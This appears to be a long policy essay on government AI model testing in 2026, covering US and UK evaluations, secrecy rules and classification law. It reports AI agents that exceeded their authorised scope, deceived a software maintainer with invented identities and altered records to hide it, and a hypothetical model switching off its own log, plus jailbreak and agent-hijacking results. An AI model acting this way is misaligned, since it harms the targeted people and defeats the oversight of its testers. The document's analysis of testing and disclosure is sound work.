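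| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About eight months behind the leading models | It cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | CAISI | Probably the most capable open-weight model, with mixed safeguards | It seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | UK AISI and CAISI | Well below the best American models at hacking | It completed a whole simulated attack once in ten attempts |

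All five reports use American models only as the standard of comparison. But in late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. In the first, the American testers disclosed that publicly known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, had worked against Claude in most cases. Neither report focused on misalignment, but in the first the American government published an awkward finding about an American product.

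### Ordinary reasons to test Chinese models

CAISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from a model-sharing site and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse access or negotiate over the report. An American company that dislikes a report can end its voluntary agreement with CAISI. That gives CAISI a reason to be cautious, but it explains only part of the pattern. The 2024 reports came out even though Anthropic and OpenAI had signed their agreements just months earlier. CAISI could also report on OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, without the company's permission.

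The government had also ordered these reports. CAISI presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a response to Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The choice of subject therefore reflects the motives of the officials who wrote the plan more than those of the testers. A memo that Reuters obtained in July 2025 gives some idea of what officials had in mind. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the State and Commerce departments were quietly grading Chinese models on how closely they followed the Communist Party's line, and might publish the results to raise awareness of the risks. Officials with that aim have little reason to publish reassuring results.

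Readers may also learn more from a public report on a Chinese model than from one on an American model. Just Security notes that American developers publish extensive documentation of their own tests, while Chinese developers do not. But the American developers choose what to include.

Findings about Chinese models have also been delayed. In the Just Security article, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release. The results then sat inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. This is one former official's account, though a first-hand one, of a government that was slow to publish bad news about a rival.

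American officials sometimes have a domestic reason to keep quiet about Chinese models. In 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using them. Officials eventually blocked this and similar proposals because they feared stifling innovation, according to Straight Arrow News. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. A warning about those models would burden the American businesses that rely on them.

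CAISI's reports are fairer than its choice of which models to test. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks, or standard tests, before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick only the tests that a rival fails. It also published the model's cost advantage. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, although it could have made the model look worse by leaving the prompt out. It disclosed that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

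### "American AI dominates"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 report on DeepSeek by claiming that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Some of the measurements support him. CAISI found that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that model were also 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker planted. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

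The performance results were closer. CAISI reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. But it tested four American models, and the best one could differ from benchmark to benchmark. A table published with CAISI's Kimi K2 evaluation gives scores for three of the four on eight benchmarks. GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, though by less than one point on a test of general knowledge. V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six. The comparison with gpt-oss was the relevant one for a business that wanted to run a model on its own computers.

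The claim about cost was also narrower than Lutnick's language suggested. It concerned one small, cheap American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's to reach a similar level of performance. By the following May, the comparison had shifted in DeepSeek's favour. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that met CAISI's criteria for a fair comparison.

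Lutnick also went beyond what the report said about risk. CAISI wrote that DeepSeek's weaknesses "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI "is dangerous and shortsighted". Weaknesses in three models from one company can't establish that about all foreign AI. His claim was spin, but mild, because anyone could read the measurements beside it. Representative Darin LaHood immediately put the evaluation to political use, telling Axios he hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

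According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese officials have made a similar claim about the American company Anthropic. They told people to uninstall its models, saying that security flaws would let the United States monitor users.

Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual safeguards, called the DeepSeek report a "political hit piece". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* he objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce, and left out other open models such as Meta's Llama. He also argues that it blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere. Some of his criticisms are stronger than others. Keeping benchmarks private stops developers from training their models to pass them, and the comparison did include one open model, gpt-oss. But Hartford is right that CAISI looked for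 Chinese political bias and not for American bias, so its test could show that American models were less biased towards Beijing but not that they were unbiased.

The V4 Pro report drew a different complaint. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the gap between the countries widens, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which it stays roughly constant. CAISI's text, however, describes an American lead of roughly eight months and does not claim that the lead is growing.

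Even the eight-month figure depends on how CAISI combined its benchmarks. It used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then gave equal weight to five fields. The three mathematics benchmarks, on which DeepSeek did well, together counted for one fifth of the result, the same as the single benchmark of abstract reasoning, on which it did badly. In simple averages of the published scores, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by about 5 points if all nine benchmarks count equally and by nearly 8 if the five fields do. Equal weighting by field is sensible, since three similar mathematics tests would otherwise dominate, but another sensible choice would have produced a smaller gap.

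### One success in ten attempts

UK AISI and CAISI led their note on Kimi K3 with a finding that played down the rival's model: it performed "significantly below" the best American models at hacking. They placed each model inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and told it to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The best models managed it on an average of 20 flaws.

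The more worrying result, that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, comes near the end of the note. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it access. The one complete run matters more to a defender than the average does, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time. But ten test runs are too few to establish the success rate, which could be under 1% or over 40%.

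The testers were open about these limits. They called the assessment preliminary, estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, and pointed out that the simulated network had no active defenders. They also published just a week after the model's release. The order of the findings may simply reflect that readers most wanted to know whether China had caught up, but it also suited an American government that wanted to show the United States was ahead.

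Representative Ro Khanna chose the opposite emphasis in his August letter to Lutnick. He quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but left out the comparison with American models (Khanna, 2026). That suited his argument that the testing centre was too weak for the danger it faced.

None of the five reports has misalignment among its main findings. A hijacked agent obeys an attacker and a jailbroken model obeys its user, so neither fault shows that a model pursues aims of its own. The clearest American evidence of misalignment that summer came from OpenAI, which disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Testers may have kept to hijacking and jailbreaks because those faults can be measured more reliably. Chinese and American models also differ in these faults, and reporting a fault they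 shared would do little to promote American models.

### The missing propaganda scores

CAISI's first two reports measured how often Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's talking points. In the second, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese, about as many as the most censored model it had tested, but only 7% in English. The next three reports have no such scores, although the Action Plan had called for this kind of test.

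Diplomacy is a plausible explanation, since a score for political censorship might offend Beijing more than a score for software engineering. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce in October 2025. Commerce Department leaders then told staff in the office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", according to two anonymous sources in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit* (Alper, 2026). The administration also shelved several measures against Chinese technology before a planned April summit. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported, also citing anonymous sources, that the administration was keeping DeepSeek off a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions.

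The dates fit this explanation only loosely. CAISI published the Kimi K2 censorship scores in December, at least six weeks after the truce. By the summer of 2026 the administration was openly criticising Chinese developers. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying capabilities from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over such copying, according to Just Security. A government trying hard to avoid offence would probably have held back these public criticisms first. None of the sources for the shelved trade measures mentioned CAISI.

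Khanna blamed unstable leadership, and the timing fits his explanation better. The V4 Pro report came out on 1 May, just after CAISI changed directors. The team testing Kimi K3 had a week and could run only some of its hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. Lack of time explains less about the GLM-5.2 report, which covered four areas of testing.

The propaganda results may also have become less useful to the officials who wanted them. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of a DeepSeek model, and that the new model did not always keep the original's censorship. CTGT has an interest in this finding because it serves businesses that might want to use such models. Evidence reported by Fortune (2026) suggests that China's controlled information system may also affect American models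 through the text they are trained on, so a broader test could embarrass American companies as well as Chinese ones.

The missing scores have made it easier to exaggerate CAISI's findings. The Just Security article says CAISI found that the models' agreement with the Party increased with every new Chinese release, in both English and Chinese. The Kimi K2 results don't support this, since that model was as censored as an older DeepSeek model in Chinese and less censored in English. The 2025 memo had reported more censorship in newer versions, according to Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, so the claim may once have been a fair summary. Without newer scores, nobody outside the government can check whether the trend resumed. Drafts of the V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports would show whether CAISI had stopped running the test or had run it and removed the results.

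### The restrictions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The American government has also warned about American models, but without publishing its evidence. The clearest case is the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on a rarely used power and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions four days later. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published on 3 August.

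The department did not say what the danger to national security was. The senators wrote that the concern was "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding", but did not say who had described it that way. If that description is right, the order looks at first sight like an overreaction. Jailbreaks sometimes work on all the leading models. In CAISI's 2025 tests, a common one worked for 8% of malicious requests on American models and 94% on DeepSeek's, and the government still left DeepSeek's models available to Americans afterwards.

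But the danger of a jailbreak also depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the Chrome test and Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, at 57%. A small flaw in the stronger model's safeguards could therefore matter more than a large one in the weaker model's. The department also had far more power over Anthropic than over a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded it. Officials could have made this argument publicly without describing the jailbreak, since CAISI published the scores a few weeks later.

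Less is known about GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited public access to it on 26 June, after discussions with the administration. The senators identified no test result, order or legal power behind the decision. OpenAI may have received a specific warning, wanted to avoid what had just happened to Anthropic, or acted on its own tests.

It is unclear how much the testers' results counted in either case. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's technology days before it went offline, but the senators still had to ask which agencies judge a model's risk and what part CAISI plays. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how they record changes they informally ask a company to make. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) summarises the letter but reports no reply from the administration.

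The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real, but argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they pointed out that the share price of a Chinese lab on the US trade blacklist had roughly doubled after the order. They did not name the lab, but Z.ai fits the description. It released GLM-5.2 four days after the order, which gave investors another good reason to buy.

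The best way to tell whether the government exaggerated would be to test the same jailbreak on other companies' models. If the jailbreak worked equally well on models of similar ability that the Commerce Department took no action against, the department either overreacted or singled out Anthropic. If it worked only on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the order was much easier to justify.

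## When is secrecy about test results justified?

The Commerce Department may have had a good reason to keep its evidence about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 secret, since criminals could use a working jailbreak for a model that hacks well. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days earlier, made secrecy the normal procedure for testing such models. Whether this secrecy is justified depends on which parts of a result officials withhold and for how long.

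### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies had to consult NIST and the White House's cyber and science advisers, and they also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

The text in the Federal Register then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read literally, this could refer only to choosing the threshold. But the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model has crossed it, and commentators generally read the sentence as giving him both decisions. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so even the company that built a model has no right to learn its result. The order does not mention telling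 Congress or the public.

A developer can choose whether to ask the government if its model qualifies, whether to hand the model over for up to 30 days, and whether to help pick the "trusted partners" who get it next. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He reads the text correctly, although the label alone imposes no duty on anyone.

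In practice, companies may feel less free than the order suggests. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers against Anthropic. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, it said publicly that the government had requested the limit, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article's claim that OpenAI complied with Anthropic's treatment in mind is a reasonable inference.

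### What has happened since August

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark, and the threshold is also classified, but the framework is not. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then cited three sources who said the White House would give the details only to companies in the process.

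Officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House excluded open-weight models from the testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", CBS News reported.

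The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a senior American official defended the request to keep new models from UK AISI by saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Without the framework's text, the British public cannot tell whether the framework contains such a policy or officials improvised it.

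### Where a misalignment finding would go

The order's benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that deceives its users but hacks badly would fall below the threshold. A model that hacks well would qualify, but its score would show only what it can do when told to, not how it behaves unprompted. NSA testers might still notice during the 30 days that a model had switched off its own log. However, their access is subject to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", and only the unpublished framework could show whether they may test for anything besides hacking, or whom they may tell.

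Misalignment was probably never the order's main concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, toward protecting AI from outside threats. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the leaked details of the framework did not seem to address many core safety concerns.

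A finding could be passed on in other ways. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make sure the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". An agency that found that its own model disobeyed instructions would have to act, but could do so in secret. CAISI could also receive the finding, though officials had reportedly stopped it from publishing model assessments.

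The White House's September accord with six technology companies is the only one of these arrangements that mentions alignment by name. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an outside auditor and announce how they would "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". A committee of each company's board would review compliance. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A misalignment finding would thus pass from a company's staff to an auditor the company pays and then to its directors. Neither account mentions a duty to tell the government or the public.

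### The case for secrecy

Publishing a test result can cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. Suppose NSA testers give a new model a popular web browser to attack, and it finds a way to take over any computer that visits a malicious page. Attackers who read the details could use the flaw that day, while the browser's maker might need weeks to repair it. Security researchers usually tell the maker privately and publish later. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. This temporary secrecy protects everyone who uses the browser.

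Test results that contain weapons knowledge are harder to publish safely, because a software update can't make that knowledge harmless. If testers record how they got a model to supply a missing step in making a nerve agent, that record will stay dangerous indefinitely.

Tests also lose their value once developers know them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and a model can solve half of them. If 40 tasks leak and the developer trains the model on them, the model will score about 70 (40 plus half of the remaining 60) without hacking any better. A developer that wanted to stay below the government's threshold could instead train the model to fail the leaked tasks, for a score of about 30. Misalignment tests are even easier to spoil, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

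Secrecy also keeps developers willing to share their models. Announcing that a particular model had passed the threshold would show foreign spies which one to steal.

These arguments justify a good deal of secrecy about hacking tests. They provide much less reason to withhold a statement such as "the model switched off its log in 10 of 50 runs", which gives an attacker nothing to copy.

### Objections to the secret benchmark

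Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a policy research group, accepts one reason for classifying the benchmark, that adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can detect. But in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), she objects that the secrecy extends much further. Researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The order also gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She notes that drug approval and vehicle safety combine published criteria with records that courts and outside experts can eventually review.

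The comparison has a weakness, because a published crash-test standard does not help anyone cause crashes. But the government could publish how it chose its threshold and how many models it has assessed without revealing any of the tasks. Hickok's point about trust abroad is also strong, because a foreign government has little reason to believe an American spy agency's secret verdict on an American product.

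The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on catching errors than on openness. The NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider with technical expertise can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

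The assessors would be a good check on honest mistakes and pressure from companies. They would be a weaker check on a government that wants a result kept quiet, because they would depend on the Pentagon for their contracts and report in secret.

Groups on the left and right objected. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public would not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners were, or the reasoning behind any outcome. The liberal Center for American Progress raised the possibility that a president could give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election, but not the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened, but voters would struggle to find out under the present rules if it did.

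### The law against hiding embarrassment

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information in the United States. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls and that falls into listed categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or weaknesses in systems that matter to national security. They must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Section 1.7 forbids classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. The order has remained in force through three changes of president, and Executive Order 14409 neither amends nor mentions it.

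The executive branch mostly enforces the classification rules itself. The Information Security Oversight Office, a small unit of the National Archives, can tell an agency to declassify information it classified in breach of them, but the agency can appeal to the President. Officials with clearance may challenge a classification. Members of the public may ask an agency to review a particular document, and may appeal its decision to a panel drawn from several agencies.

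That panel has released more text from well over half of the documents it has ruled on, which suggests that agencies often classify too much. But it sees only the cases that persistent people bring, appeals can take years, and it focuses more on whether the information still needs protection than on why someone classified it. Challengers do much worse in court. Judges defer to officials' predictions of harm, and they have generally held that properly classified information stays secret even if its release would embarrass an agency. Section 1.7 applies only if the classifier had an improper motive, which an outsider can rarely prove.

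Officials who break the rule are unlikely to be punished. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former head of the oversight office, filed a complaint that the NSA had wilfully classified a harmless document. Prosecutors had used the document to charge Thomas Drake, a former NSA official. Leonard called it the most deliberate case of improper classification he had seen, but the government punished nobody.

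Section 1.7 also does nothing about unclassified material, such as the voluntary framework. For that the public must rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which has nine exemptions. Four of them could cover AI tests:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, including the hacking benchmark.
- Exemption 3 protects information that another statute makes secret. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, even if it is unclassified.
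- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, such as details of an unreleased model.
- Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal advice, such as an argument between testers over a verdict.

An agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Hickok's statement that the order leaves no way to obtain results through information requests is therefore too absolute. But it may be nearly true for results held only by the NSA, so moving tests from CAISI to the NSA makes the results harder to obtain, whatever they contain.

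Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit that tests some of these limits. The suit seeks the framework's text, its legal authority and the list of participating companies from the Commerce Department, the Treasury and two White House offices. Exemption 1 should not cover an unclassified text, and Exemption 5 is hard to apply because officials have finished the document and shown it to companies. Delay may still defeat the request. Protect Democracy argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks", because Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government's Gold Eagle programme needs.

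### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, saying the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission.

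The trial judge ruled for the widows, but in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court reversed his decision by six votes to three. The majority held that a judge must be satisfied that disclosure carries a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, but should not automatically insist on reading the document. The justices upheld the government's secrecy claim without reading the report. The widows then settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

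Judith Loether, whose father died in the crash, found the declassified report in 2000. It concluded that the aircraft had been unsafe to fly because the Air Force had not made changes ordered to prevent engine fires. It also described possible mistakes by the crew. It mentioned the secret equipment but did not explain how it worked.

The families returned to court and alleged fraud, but a federal appeals court rejected the allegation in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The families had to prove that government lawyers or officials had deliberately deceived the Supreme Court. The judges thought the Air Force's claim could reasonably cover the workings of the B-29 as well as the secret equipment, so they could not call it false.

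The Air Force may therefore have been sincere, and in 1953 details of a bomber that could carry nuclear weapons may have seemed worth hiding. But it could have shown the report to the trial judge, or released the findings about negligence and withheld any passage about the equipment. The justices treated the report as a single secret, so the Air Force did not have to justify withholding each part. Congress has since allowed judges in freedom-of-information cases to examine classified records privately, although judges often rely on officials' sworn statements instead.

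### Sorting an imaginary report

Suppose government testers run a new model 50 times, and it switches off the log of its own activity in ten of those runs. In two of the ten it does so through a previously unknown flaw in widely used logging software. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks.

| Part of the report | When to publish it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: the model disabled its monitoring without being told to | Now | Other developers can check for the fault, and attackers learn nothing they can copy |
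| Failure rate | Now, with the number of runs | Ten failures in 50 runs fit a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 34%, so readers need both numbers |
| Test design | An outline now, the full set-up once testers stop using it | Readers must be able to judge how artificial the scenario was, but developers could train on the full version |
| Prompts | One or two examples now, the rest once testers stop using them | The same danger of training applies |
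| Exploit details | After users have had time to install a repair | Attackers could use the flaw immediately |
| Model identity | On release day, or now if people already use the model | An unreleased product is a commercial secret, but users need to know which model has the fault |

Testers should permanently withhold only the details of how a model helped with a mass-casualty weapon, and even then they could disclose that its safeguards had failed.

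If the published verdict mentioned a flaw in logging software, attackers would know where to look, so testers should withhold that detail until the flaw is fixed. Leaving the model unnamed may protect it only briefly, because so few companies build such systems that reporters can guess which one it is. The prompts matter most to critics who suspect that the testers invited the bad behaviour. Testers can address that suspicion by showing all the prompts to outside scientists who agree to keep them confidential.

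Military use would change some of these answers. If the Pentagon already ran the model on a secret network, an enemy might try to provoke the fault there. Officials could then classify the network's use of the model and still disclose the fault in the commercial product. If only the military used the model, officials could reasonably withhold almost everything.

An official who wanted to classify the failure rate would have to describe the damage that disclosure would cause. Customers losing confidence in American AI would be an embarrassment, which is not a valid reason under section 1.7. The official might be able to justify classification on national security grounds if disclosure would show an enemy how often the government's surveillance system fails to keep records.

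Delayed publication needs a release date, or the delay can last 30 years, as it did for the Windscale report. The testers could publish a list of the withheld parts with a reason and a release date for each, such as 90 days for an exploit. The list would also confirm that the test took place, so a government with bad news could no longer benefit from uncertainty about whether it did. To extend a deadline, an official would have to sign a new reason, which investigators could later compare with the withheld text.

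## Have other governments been more candid?

While American officials reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing, UK AISI kept releasing results about the same companies' models. Several were unwelcome to the companies, and one embarrassed the institute itself. This may be partly because Britain has no domestic rival to OpenAI or Anthropic to protect, though its government has other reasons to keep those companies happy.

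### What Britain published in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from general release. The British institute, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days later, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack that British and American testers later used on Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model,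 Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

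The institute risked little by publishing these results. Anthropic had already said publicly that Mythos was too good at hacking to release, and an official test that supported this claim did the company no harm. Soon afterwards the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the same 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert exercises and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The lower figure for Mythos Preview may reflect a change in the set of exercises.

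The institute's August report was a harder test of its candour, because it concerned misalignment and the testers' own mistakes. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), testers had been testing seven models in a hacking exercise, with live internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

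In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented online identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

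Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have gone out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

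The institute also described its own mistakes. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The testers had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough. The faulty prompt can't explain all the misbehaviour, however, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

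The institute disclosed all this on 4 August, a week after the alarm, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It probably could not have kept the incident secret, because the agent had acted on a public website, a member of the public had examined the agent's code in a secure environment, and the institute had to ask GitHub, which hosts the project, to help clean up. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by their own models in the previous weeks, so Britain was not the first to admit such a failure. Still, the institute could have been much vaguer. It named both models, gave the number of runs and, in October, published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

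Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that two models had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions", that the actions had failed, and that the institute had "caught it and stopped it quickly". The testers did stop the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the maintainer, not the institute, caught the malicious code. "Deliberate" was also a stronger claim than the institute had made, since it could not yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. Narayan's statement was mild spin that exaggerated both the models' intent and the testers' control over them, though anyone could check it against the report.

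### Astra and the hardest test

In September the British institute published a misalignment result that seemed to conflict with OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it described the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". The institute had tested Astra before its release, in a simulation with the model's cyber filters off. GPT-5.5 never carried out a complete attack on software outside the permitted scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

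Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. After the testers rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. This partly answers the criticism of the July runs, in which the agents had no clear rule about the internet. The main remaining doubt is whether Astra behaved differently because it had detected that its surroundings were simulated.

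Both organisations may be right, because a model can stay within its limits more often across ordinary work and still break them more often in one dangerous situation. OpenAI drew its conclusion from a broad suite of tests, including a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. The institute recreated the kind of situation in which earlier models had gone wrong. A reader who had only OpenAI's summary would not have known about the institute's result.

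The institute published its own post on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's release. The news site Forkast had reported a version of the finding by about 7 September, but the public did not get the full comparison until customers were already using Astra. Customers may learn the result of a pre-release test only after launch, although the developer can act on it beforehand.

The most recent major result came on 1 December. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack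 AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute disclosed that it had accidentally made the test easier by misconfiguring a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. It had also turned off a Windows security feature because of a technical conflict, and no human defenders were on duty.

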